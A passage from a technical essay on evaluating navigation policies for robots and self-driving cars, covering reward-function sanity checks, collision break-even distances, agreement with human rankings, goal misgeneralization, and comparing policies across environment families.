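An evaluator can combine the two options by fixing the utility in advance, using it to rank the policies, and publishing the vector and the break-even weights beside the ranking. The vector should cover individual episodes as well as averages, because a product of averages is not the average of the products. Suppose a car completes one route with a penalty of 0.2 and drives 20 per cent of another without a fault, which gives a penalty of 1. Both routes score 20, so the driving score is 20, but the average completion of 60 per cent times the average penalty of 0.6 gives 36. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' results, the average completion of 68.5 per cent times the average penalty of 0.04 gives 2.7, but the driving score was 0.96. The averages alone are not enough to recompute that score under the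 2.1 formula, but a record of each route's length, completion and infractions would be.

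## Checking that a utility reflects what stakeholders want

Fixing a utility in advance stops an evaluator from picking a formula that favours a particular policy, but the formula can still be wrong. Its designer may have left out something that people in the building care about, or chosen a weight that looks severe but still lets a policy that does a lot of harm score well. A separate utility is meant to expose faults in the training reward, but no later step exposes faults in the utility itself, so someone has to test it before it is used to rank policies.

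Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the papers closely, in most cases writing to the authors for missing details. Most of the checks work equally well on any function that scores a whole trajectory. Failing any of the first four means the function has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning. The first three checks need only the formula and some arithmetic, so a designer can run them before testing any robots.

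### Terms that describe behaviour instead of outcomes

The first check is for shaping. Knox and colleagues found clear cases in 13 of the 19 papers and arguable ones in two more. The shaping terms rewarded habits such as overtaking, staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, and one penalized changing lanes. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when a car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

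Of the 13 papers, eight were examined closely, and none of these separated the shaping from the true reward or gave a guarantee, such as the one for potential-based shaping, that the shaping would leave the best policy unchanged. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of them reported that its racing cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track. Only three of the eight reported returns. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether frequent crashes came from a poor learner or from a reward that penalised crashing too little.

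Shaping terms can be justified in a training reward because they can help a robot learn, but not in a utility that only scores finished policies. For each term in the utility, the designer can ask whether anyone would still care about it if every other outcome stayed the same. Chiang and colleagues' training reward includes a term for clearance from obstacles. Clearance from furniture fails this test, since nobody minds a robot passing 10 cm from a filing cabinet without touching it. Clearance from people passes, because being crowded is unpleasant in itself.

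A term for a real outcome can also conflict with safety, but this is less worrying. A charge for fuel discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But if the charge matches the real price of fuel, the cost of a crash far outweighs it. Knox and colleagues point out that optimising correctly weighted outcomes may trade one against another but will not lower overall utility, whereas optimising a shaping term can lower it.

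### A crash halfway against a parked car

For the second check, the designer picks two trajectories where nobody disputes which is better and tests whether the function scores the better one higher. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. They had enough information to calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher.

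Here are three of the published rewards, with the running example of the delivery robot added:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Delivery robot's training reward | 5 | 0 | 30 |

The published figures leave out discounting, assume faultless driving up to the crash, and in some cases use a guessed route length. Better guesses would hardly change the first row, where the reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. That penalty equals the reward for driving 0.02 millimetres.

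The delivery robot's reward has a milder version of the same fault. A robot that drives 10 m, hits a visitor and goes no further earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, while a robot that stays at its charging station earns 0. The designer could correct the ranking of these two robots by deducting more than 10 points for a contact.

These results show that none of the seven rewards could also serve as a deployment utility. The rewards may still have been suitable for training, since a limited learner may need a reward that differs from the designer's aims.

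Evaluation measures can fail this check too. Arrival minus contact passes, because it gives the crash −1 and the parked robot 0. CARLA's driving score fails, because a car that hits another vehicle halfway along the route scores 50 × 0.60 = 30 and a parked car scores 0. The revised penalty only lowers the 30 to 29. This ranking is tolerable in a contest where every entrant has to drive, but the score should not be used to decide whether a car goes on the road. SPL gives both trajectories zero, although the parked one is clearly better.

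Other pairs whose ranking is undisputed expose other faults. Suppose a utility measures the share of the route completed. One taxi always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues say they would much rather use the service that cancels. The same applies to parcels, because staff can still deliver one that never left the post room but would have to search for one that a robot abandoned in a corridor.

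### How many collisions a utility tolerates

A function that puts the crash below the parked car may still accept far too many crashes. The third check measures how many. It adds a successful trip, and asks what probability of success p would make setting off exactly as good as staying parked:

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

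Knox and colleagues call this the indifference point and convert it into a distance. At this probability, each crash comes with p/(1 − p) successful trips, plus the half trip that ended in the crash:

distance per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

A robot scores higher than a parked one only if it drives further than this distance between collisions, so the distance is the minimum safety standard that the utility function sets for driving.

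Suppose the delivery robot's designer responds to the second check by raising the contact penalty from 5 to 500, fifty times the arrival bonus. A crash halfway now scores 10 − 500 = −490, staying put scores 0 and a success scores 30. The break-even success probability is therefore p = 490/520, or 0.942, and p/(1 − p) = 490/30, or 16.3. On a 20 m route, the break-even distance is (16.3 + 0.5) × 20, or about 337 m. Even with the new penalty, a robot that hits something once in every 18 trips scores higher on average than one that stays parked.

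The arrival-minus-contact utility does much worse. Its scores of 1, 0 and −1 give p = 0.5 and one collision per 30 m. That might be acceptable if the contacts were only brushes against table legs, but not if they involved people.

A deployer can also choose the weight by working backwards from a tolerable collision rate, which people may find easier to name than a weight. If a success scores 1, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −c, then p/(1 − p) = c, and the distance per collision is (c + 0.5) times the route length. A building manager who would accept one collision per 10 km on 20 m routes needs c = 499.5. With this weight, policy B from the earlier comparison still scores higher than policy A, but B's score is 0.88 − 499.5 × 0.01, or about −4.1, so staying parked is better than deploying either policy.

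Stakeholders may be able to use an existing monetary value for the worst outcomes. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing as many terms as possible in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. An operator earning $5 per delivery would then weight one expected death as heavily as the earnings from about 2.3 million deliveries.

The break-even distance depends on route length and on the score for doing nothing, two things that designers may not think of as part of the utility. With c = 499.5 on 200 m routes, the robot would need to drive 100 km per collision to score better than staying parked. The score for doing nothing falls as the time limit increases if the function penalizes each step. The intersection reward in the table has a break-even distance of about 110 m with a 20-second limit. With a 60-second limit, the parked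 car would score −3 instead of −1 and the distance would drop to about 47 m, even though the collision penalty would be the same.

### The drunk teenage driver

That intersection reward was one of the two published functions that passed the second check. The other, for driving through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. This distance is based on a crash score of about −2,342, calculated from the reward's formula, rather than the −516 printed in the paper's appendix. The remaining seven have no break-even distance because they score even a guaranteed crash above staying parked.

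Knox and colleagues compared these distances with human driving. None of the nine functions set a stricter standard than their estimate for a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17. Under the strictest function, a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable.

The estimate is very rough. It multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes per kilometre for drivers of that age by 37, the increase in risk that a separate study found for drivers at or above the US legal alcohol limit. Police reports miss many minor collisions, and the multiplier may not apply to teenagers. The reward calculations also rely on assumed route lengths, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But even a hundredfold error would leave a twentyfold gap, so the conclusion probably holds for the other eight.

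The comparison also loosely bounds the crash risk that American society tolerates. Society lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids them to drive drunk, so its own indifference point should lie between the crash rates of sober and drunk 16-year-old drivers. An office robot needs a different reference, such as the record of the trolleys or couriers it would replace.

One objection is that penalties this heavy would stop a robot from learning. For the delivery reward to require 10 km of driving per collision, the contact penalty would have to be about 15,000. A robot early in training that crashes on every second trip would then average about −7,500 points per trip, against 0 for standing still. It would learn to stand still and might never get the practice it needs to improve.

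Knox and colleagues reply that this problem should be solved in the training method, because the acceptable risk of hitting someone is part of the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or give the penalty a low weight at first and raise it to its true value as the robot improves. The low weight is then temporary shaping, and the robot trains on the true reward once it ends. This seems right in principle, but they did not test it and leave a demonstration to future work. The objection does not apply to a utility that only ranks finished policies.

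### Loopholes, gaps and double counting

The fourth check applies when trained policies repeatedly do something undesirable. The designer takes one such trajectory, edits it as little as possible to remove the fault, and scores both versions. A higher score for the original suggests a loophole. CARLA's old driving score, for example, gives a higher score to an original in which the car stops early than to an edited version in which it drives on. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed and patched them.

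A missing term is harder to notice, because whatever it would have measured has no effect on the score. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) listed nine driving papers whose rewards ignore passenger comfort, and found that the rewards they reviewed consistently overlooked costs such as fuel. A utility of arrival minus contact also leaves things out, since a delivery robot would get full marks for arriving an hour late after trapping three visitors against a wall without touching them.

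The opposite fault is to count one outcome twice. If a utility penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it penalizes collision damage to the robot twice. Removing the collision term would ignore harm to people, and removing the repair term would ignore ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the robot, then dropping the last part because repair costs already cover it.

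The last two checks concern how designers arrived at the function and how they reported it. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy satisfied them, which risks fitting the reward to one learning algorithm. Designers can legitimately revise a utility after watching robots if the videos reveal an outcome nobody had thought of, but not because a favourite policy came second. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Such details belong with the formula, as the effect of the time limit on the intersection reward shows.

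Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating driving rewards, but they criticise this one as hard to apply by hand because, they argue, driving is too complex for anyone to verify manually that a reward never encourages bad behaviour. They suggest starting with programs that generate critical traffic scenarios. Their criticism is fair for the search for loopholes, but much less so for the crash and parked-car comparisons, which take a few minutes and exposed flaws in most of the functions.

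### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

Comparing one pair at a time shows that a function has a fault but not how often it disagrees with people. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure of this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A stakeholder ranks a set of trajectories, or as many pairs of them as is practical. The function being tested ranks the same trajectories by their scores. The coefficient then measures how well the two rankings agree, using a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

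coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result runs from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for full agreement.

The set can include gambles as well as single trajectories. An example from Muslimani and colleagues has a successful drive, a parked car, a crash, and a risky car that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise. They expect a person to put the parked car above the risky one, which gives the order success, parked, risky, crash. The functions discussed so far compare with that ranking as follows, taking every crash as halfway and every success as a shortest path:

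| Function | Success | Risky | Parked | Crash | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery reward, contact penalty 5 | 30 | 27.5 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 |
| SPL | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Arrival minus contact | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | 0.67 |
| Delivery reward, contact penalty 500 | 30 | −22 | 0 | −490 | 1 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. Arrival minus contact orders five pairs correctly and reverses one, ranking the risky robot above the parked one, so it scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. SPL reverses the same pair and also ties the crash with the parked robot.

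The last row shows the method's main weakness. The reward with a penalty of 500 scores a perfect 1, although it allows a collision every 337 m. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of crashing is too crude to reveal this. If the stakeholder's limit is one crash in 500 trips, the set should include gambles slightly safer and slightly riskier than that. The coefficient also counts every pair equally, so misordering two nearly identical deliveries lowers it as much as ranking a crash above a parked robot.

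Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, for example from partly trained policies with different rewards. In their small test world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but evaluating navigation in a building full of people probably requires more. Both trajectories in a pair should also start from the same state or distribution of states, because otherwise potential-based shaping could change the coefficient.

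### What the user studies found

In the 2025 study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a four-by-four grid. They had to pick the function that better matched a ranking of 12 trajectories from a "domain expert". With only the functions and the ranking, they picked the one that trained better policies 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95 per cent with a plot of the two rankings. They also reported a much lower mental workload.

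Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the task's own measure, the time the agent spent without hunger, instead of asking a human expert. They used the same measure to decide which choice was right. The study therefore shows that the coefficient conveys the information in a ranking, but it can't show whether a real stakeholder's ranking captures what that person wants. It also leaves out the time a person would need to produce a ranking.

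*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up that used human judgements. One author watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward to match those preferences. All of them could see the return of every trajectory in the 15 pairs they were shown, and six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when the practitioners had the coefficient and 20 per cent when they did not.

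The difference is statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The second group's mean and standard error, both 0.20, would result from one complete success and four complete failures, so one more success would have narrowed the gap considerably. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

Instead of using the ranking, a deployer could have a language model turn a written description into a function. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this on tasks with a known true reward, using the coefficient over 500 trajectories. In a highway task where only average speed mattered, a detailed description led to a function with a coefficient of 1.00. When the true reward balanced speed against safe distances, the kind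 of trade-off a navigation utility has to express, an equally detailed description led to a coefficient of only 0.17. A model had written that description after reading the reward's code. Results on other tasks were mixed, and each figure averages only three runs.

### When stakeholders disagree or misjudge

The coefficient compares a function with one ranking, and both papers leave the problem of several experts to future work. Suppose a customer in a hurry prefers sending the risky robot to sending none, and a visitor prefers that it stay parked. Arrival minus contact scores 1 against the customer's ranking and 0.67 against the visitor's. The reward with a penalty of 500 scores 0.67 against the customer's and 1 against the visitor's. Both functions average 0.83, which hides the disagreement, so an evaluator should report a coefficient for each stakeholder.

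Taking a majority vote on each pair can fail in a different way. Say a customer, a cleaner and a visitor compare three faults, and each lists them from most to least acceptable:

- Customer: scuffed wall, frightened visitor, late parcel
- Cleaner: frightened visitor, late parcel, scuffed wall
- Visitor: late parcel, scuffed wall, frightened visitor

Two of the three stakeholders prefer a scuffed wall to a frightened visitor, two prefer a frightened visitor to a late parcel, and two prefer a late parcel to a scuffed wall. This majority ranking is circular, so no utility can match it, and the coefficient's definition assumes that the human ranking is not circular. Someone therefore has to decide whose preferences count for which outcomes.

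Different preferences can lead to very different reward functions. In the follow-up, Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 on preferences for either aggressive or timid driving. The aggressive model had almost no collision penalty and a weight of 2.7 on overtaking, while the timid model had a collision penalty of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking. Each model fit the preferences used to train it, and the resulting cars drove in the preferred style, with far more collisions in the aggressive case.

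People also misjudge what they see, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the stakeholder really believes. Occasional errors are less of a problem than consistent ones. The training method in the follow-up uses a smooth approximation of the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit where the approximation becomes exact, random errors do not change which reward function comes out best, provided each pair is more likely to be labeled correctly than not. That condition fails if, for example, everyone watches from a camera angle that hides the robot's contacts with people's feet. Most viewers would then mislabel the same pairs, and collecting more labels would make the error look more certain without correcting it.

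Pairs that the model gets badly wrong also have little effect on training with the smooth coefficient, which protects the model from careless labels. But in some of those pairs, the viewer may have noticed something the function has no term for, such as a robot blocking a wheelchair user's way. An evaluator should replay the clips and ask the viewer to explain the label before discarding these pairs as noise.

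## Comparing policies across environment families

A utility can match what people want and still favour the wrong policy if every test takes place in the same kind of building. The test floor plans may lack a feature that a policy handles badly, or two policies with different habits may behave identically on all of them. In either case, the evaluator has to change the environment, because the policies behave well in the episodes being scored and better scoring wouldn't help.

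### Terrain missing from the training maps

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths. Her reward produces this behaviour on every map she has considered. None of those maps contains lava, so the reward has no term for it, and the robot later drives through lava on its way to the gold.

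They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but only for the maps she had in mind. Let φ(τ) list some quantities for a trajectory, such as metres driven on carpet, on tile and on wet floor, and let the return be w · φ(τ) for a list of weights w. The designer writes the weights w̃ with a training map M in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour on M, as judged by her true weights w*:

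P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average of φ when the robot follows w̃ on M, and β reflects how reliably the designer picks good weights. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a probability for each possible w*. If M has no wet floor, the wet-floor entry of φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes, so the true weight for wet floor drops out of the formula and the robot learns nothing about it. The robot then plans cautiously by comparing each route's worst case over the plausible weights.

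Suppose a delivery robot's reward subtracts 1 point for each metre travelled. One route is 12 m long and crosses 3 m of wet floor, and a dry detour is 20 m long. Under the reward as written, the short route scores higher, at −12 against −20. If wet floor might carry an extra penalty of up to 10 points per metre, the short route scores −42 in the worst case, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. If the extra penalty is at most 2 points per metre, the worst case is −18, and the robot drives through the water.

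In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' small gridworlds, robots that planned this way mostly avoided the lava. But such a robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including harmless or useful terrain, and someone still has to choose the range of plausible weights.

A task utility G can also omit events that matter in a new kind of building. If G counts only arrivals and contacts, slipping on a wet floor lowers the score only when the robot hits something or fails to arrive. Evaluators who add a new kind of building should watch some recordings for events that G doesn't count, and revise G if necessary before they rank any policies.

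### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even a reward that is correct everywhere can produce a policy that pursues a different goal, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it tended to go to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

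The reward was correct in both experiments, but "reach the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same behaviour on the training levels. Similarly, if the parcel desk stands at the far end of the corridor on every map used to train a delivery robot, a policy that drives to the desk and one that drives to the end of the corridor produce the same trajectories on those maps. No function of the trajectory can distinguish the two policies there, so the evaluator has to move the desk to tell them apart. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common.

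Here, "goal" means what the agent reliably does, whether or not the network represents a goal internally. The term helps distinguish a robot that gets lost in an unfamiliar building from one that navigates well but drives to the wrong desk. A success rate counts both as failures, although only the first robot needs better navigation. To tell them apart, evaluators should record where each failed episode ended and whether the robot signalled that it had arrived.

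*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) reports both for real robots. It tests five published models that steer towards a goal image using a camera and a chain of stored photographs of the route. In one task, the robot had to pass two open doors and enter a third. NoMaD and CrossFormer signalled arrival in all five of their trials but ended on average 8.0 m and 10.6 m from the goal. This resembles the misplaced confidence of the CoinRun agent, although the likely cause is different. These models learned by imitating human drivers, and the doorways look alike, so the models may have confused them.

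### New starts and new layouts

The mildest evaluation family keeps the training distribution and changes only the random seeds, which set details such as the start and goal. It tests whether a policy has memorised particular episodes and provides a nominal score to compare with scores in harder families.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, provide both kinds of score for a simulated four-legged robot. Their method trains the policy together with a safety filter, a program that predicts whether the robot could still brake to a stop without hitting anything and changes the policy's command if it could not. The training maps are five hand-made arrangements of round pillars in a 15 m square. Three new layouts then depart from them by degrees:

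- Low shift keeps the rows of pillars, adds more of them and swaps the start and goal areas.
- Medium shift narrows the passages between the rows.
- High shift changes the pillars' sizes, adds a square obstacle and leaves even tighter gaps.

Each method attempted 500 episodes per new layout. A collision with an obstacle, a fall or contact with the boundary wall ended the episode as a failure. These are the success rates of four methods with their safety filters on:

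| Method | Training maps | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFTER | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| SEA-Nav | 91.2% | 93.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| CBF-CF | 90.1% | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
| CBF-RL | 84.8% | 61.2% | 46.2% | 31.0% |

SEA-Nav looks like a reasonable second choice on the training maps, and it does even better in the low-shift layout. In the high-shift layout it fails in every episode, although nothing in the first two columns suggests that it would. The two methods it beat in the other three columns still succeed there in about a third of episodes.

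SAFTER leads in every column of this table, but it does not consistently beat another version of the same approach, which corrects the commands with a slower calculation. That version succeeded in 75.0 per cent of medium-shift episodes, well below SAFTER's rate, and in 67.4 per cent of high-shift episodes, somewhat above SAFTER's rate.

A third comparison concerns the training reward. SAFTER's reward discourages the policy from proposing commands that the filter has to correct. Cinun and Hu also trained a version without this term:

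| Layout | Success, with term | Success, without | Failure, with term | Failure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low shift | 98.8% | 95.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Medium shift | 88.6% | 94.4% | 11.4% | 1.8% |
| High shift | 61.4% | 76.2% | 38.6% | 20.6% |

The remaining episodes timed out. Judged by success rate, the term helps under low shift, the layout closest to training, and hurts under medium and high shift. If the utility also counts failures, the version without the term is still better under medium and high shift, where it has more arrivals and fewer failures. It is also better under low shift if the utility penalizes one failure more than it rewards 3.2 arrivals.

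Test environments can also differ from the training environments mainly in size. In *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulated environments 30 m square and tested it in environments 50 m square from the same generator. The robot has a depth camera and receives a suggested path of 15 waypoints, which it may follow or ignore. Over 2,250 episodes with the best possible path, the policy succeeded 87 per cent of the time with an SPL of 0.82, compared with 83 per cent and 0.75 for an earlier policy that received no path.

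Haro and colleagues also broke some results down by route length, which matters because a robot has more chances to go wrong on a long route. They compared the full model with a version trained without a bonus for taking shortcuts, and gave both versions poor suggested paths:

| Shortest route | Full model, success | Without shortcut bonus, success |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 89% | 92% |
| 10–20 m | 89% | 91% |
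| 20–30 m | 88% | 87% |
| 30–50 m | 82% | 82% |
| 50–60 m | 71% | 69% |
| 60–70 m | 70% | 54% |

The version without the bonus seems the better choice for a deployer whose corridors are all under 20 m. If deliveries were a mix of the shortest and longest routes in the table, the full model would arrive more often than that version once the longest routes made up about 16 per cent of deliveries. The number of test routes in the longest band is not published, so the 16-point gap there may be less certain than it looks.

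### Noise in sensing and guidance

The suggested paths in that comparison came from a separate family in which the guidance is wrong. Haro and colleagues moved waypoints by up to 2 m, compared with 1 m in training, and chose paths between 1.25 and 3.33 times as long as the best one. The full model's overall success rate fell from 87 to 83 per cent and its SPL from 0.82 to 0.74. The policy that receives no path performs almost exactly the same, and it is a useful control because bad guidance can't affect it. This suggests that with bad guidance the full model loses the benefit of good guidance but does little worse than it would with none.

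Training on imperfect paths appears essential. When given poor paths, a version trained only on perfect ones succeeded on 63 per cent of the shortest routes and 5 per cent of the longest.

Guerrier and colleagues tested the effect of noise by adding motion blur or sun flare to the stored photographs but not to the live camera images. They did this only in a 3.7 m corridor and only with GNM and ViNT, the two models that had reached the goal there in all three trials with clean photographs. In six trials each with altered photographs, GNM recognised the goal three times and ViNT five times, but ViNT stopped slightly closer to the goal on average than it had with clean photographs. The noise therefore seems to have affected goal recognition more than steering, though three trials per condition are too few to establish much.

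Several faults often occur together in practice. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) tested a policy trained in a clean simulation among moving obstacles with sensor noise, missed obstacles, delays and imprecise control. Missed obstacles alone reduced success by more than 5 per cent, and each of the other faults alone reduced it by roughly 1 to 3 per cent. All of them together reduced it by more than 10 per cent, and by more than 15 per cent in the most crowded environment. An evaluator who tested only single faults might judge each loss acceptable, so the matrix should include at least one family that combines likely faults.

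A test with noisy sensors does not always show how a policy handles new conditions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods for steering an unmanned boat at three levels of sensor noise. Their method succeeded in 63 per cent of episodes at the lowest level and 42 per cent at the highest. The learned policies had also trained on noisy readings, so the scores indicate how well each method copes with noise it has had the chance to learn about, rather than with a sensor fault that is new to it.

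### Changed dynamics and disturbances

Other families change how the robot moves or what acts on it. Zhang and colleagues' boats, for example, had to cross water with four whirlpools and six obstacles whose positions changed between episodes. For a delivery robot, the equivalent might be a heavy parcel, a worn wheel, a slippery floor or a slower computer.

Xu and colleagues tested NavRL++ with several speed limits. Among moving obstacles, it succeeded in 88.3 per cent of trials with its usual limit of 2 m/s and in 81.1 per cent with a limit of 1.5 m/s. A deployer who lowered the limit as a precaution might therefore get more failures, perhaps because a slower robot is less able to get out of the way. Updating the commands twice a second instead of 50 times cut success to 72.9 per cent.

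Moving obstacles alone can reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues compared an older policy, NavRL, with a variant that had better training and some practice with simulated faults but lacked the final network design. In the least crowded environment with only fixed obstacles, NavRL succeeded in 85.5 per cent of trials and the variant in 66.4 per cent. When they added 60 moving obstacles, NavRL fell to 52.2 per cent and the variant rose to 89.0 per cent. Each figure averages 10,000 trials, so random variation in starts and goals can't explain a reversal this large.

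The finished policies also ran in a second simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot mass, where NavRL++ stayed well ahead of NavRL. But NavRL succeeded more often in the new simulator than in the original one with faults added (68 per cent against 52 in the least crowded environment with moving obstacles). An unfamiliar simulator is not necessarily a harder test, so a good score in one may not demonstrate robustness.

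### Scenarios found by search

Random sampling rarely produces the situations in which a good policy fails, so falsification methods search for them directly. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2026) applies one to ships that must give way to another vessel. The give-way rule requires the ship to make a clear turn within a set time once a risk of collision has persisted.

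The search varies the other vessel's steering and acceleration and runs the policy against each variation, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. It first looks for an encounter in which the rule applies. It then reduces the margin by which the policy obeys the rule until the margin becomes negative, which means the policy has broken the rule. The other vessel must obey its own traffic rules throughout. Otherwise, the search could produce a vessel that rams the robot, and such a collision would reveal little about the robot's policy.

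Müller and colleagues trained one agent on random scenarios and three on scenarios from such searches, then tested all four on 10,000 scenarios of each kind. The ranges below cover the three search-trained agents, except for goals in searched scenarios, where the range covers all four agents:

| | Random tests, ordinary agent | Random tests, search-trained | Searched tests, ordinary agent | Searched tests, search-trained |
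|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% | 26.3–30.6% | 26.3–30.6% |
| Rule applies | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Obeys the rule when it applies | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | at least 71.7% |
| Breaks the rule, all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% | 42.4% | at most 13.3% |

On random scenarios, the ordinary agent earns a higher return and reaches far more goals than the search-trained agents, and it breaks the rule in only slightly more scenarios. A search-trained agent would rank first only if a violation had more than 30 times the weight of an arrival. This threshold is rough because it depends on a difference in violations of less than one percentage point. On the searched scenarios, the agents reach similar numbers of goals, but the ordinary agent breaks the rule at least three times as often, so a violation needs only about 0.15 times the weight of an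 arrival for a search-trained agent to rank first.

Nobody knows how often such encounters occur at sea, so the 42.4 per cent is not a forecast of how often the ship would break the rule there. The comparison also favours the search-trained agents, which had already trained on situations like those in the test because the searched scenarios came from their training pools.

A fresh search against each finished policy would avoid this, as long as every policy faced the same number of attempts. But each policy would then face different scenarios, chosen for its own weaknesses. Evaluators could report both how often a fresh search succeeds against each policy and how all the policies perform on the combined scenarios from these searches.

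### The score matrix

The results of such tests can be arranged in a matrix with one row per policy and one column per family. The entry for policy π and family F is J_F(π), the policy's average task utility in that family. SAFTER's results above form such a matrix, with success as the utility.

We now compare two delivery policies, again called A and B but unrelated to the earlier pair, across three environment families: the training floor plan with new seeds, unfamiliar floor plans, and a faulty lidar.

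| Policy | New seeds | Unfamiliar floor plans | Faulty lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Neither policy is better in every column, so the evaluator needs a summary. The deployment-weighted mean multiplies each score by the share w_F of deliveries expected under those conditions:

J(π) ≈ Σ_F w_F · J_F(π)

If 80 per cent of deliveries resemble the first family, 15 per cent the second and 5 per cent the third, A scores 0.72 + 0.1275 + 0.02 = 0.87 and B scores 0.64 + 0.117 + 0.035 = 0.79. Other summaries favour B:

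| Summary | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with weights 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.79 | A |
| Mean with equal weights | 0.72 | 0.76 | B |
| Worst family | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |
| Average over the worst 20% of deliveries | 0.74 | 0.76 | B |
| Largest drop from the first family | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |

The worst-family score is the minimum over the row. It needs no weights, so it suits cases where nobody can estimate them, but a family that accounts for one delivery in a million can decide the result. It also can't distinguish between policies if one family is so hard that every policy scores zero on it. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea in training. Their method groups the boat's experience by type of noise and reduces the prediction error in the group where it is largest.

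The tail average lies between the mean and the minimum. To calculate it, an evaluator takes deliveries from the lowest-scoring family upward until they make up a chosen share of the total, then averages their scores. For A, the worst 20 per cent consists of the 5 per cent with a faulty lidar and the 15 per cent on unfamiliar floor plans, giving (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.85)/0.20 = 0.74. B has the higher tail average until the tail covers about a quarter of deliveries, after which A does. With enough data, an evaluator could apply the same calculation to individual episodes, which would also include the bad deliveries within otherwise easy families.

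The drop from nominal is the score in the first family minus the score in another. It helps engineers see which changes lower the score, but they shouldn't use it to rank policies, because a robot that never leaves its charging station scores equally badly in every family and so has no drop.

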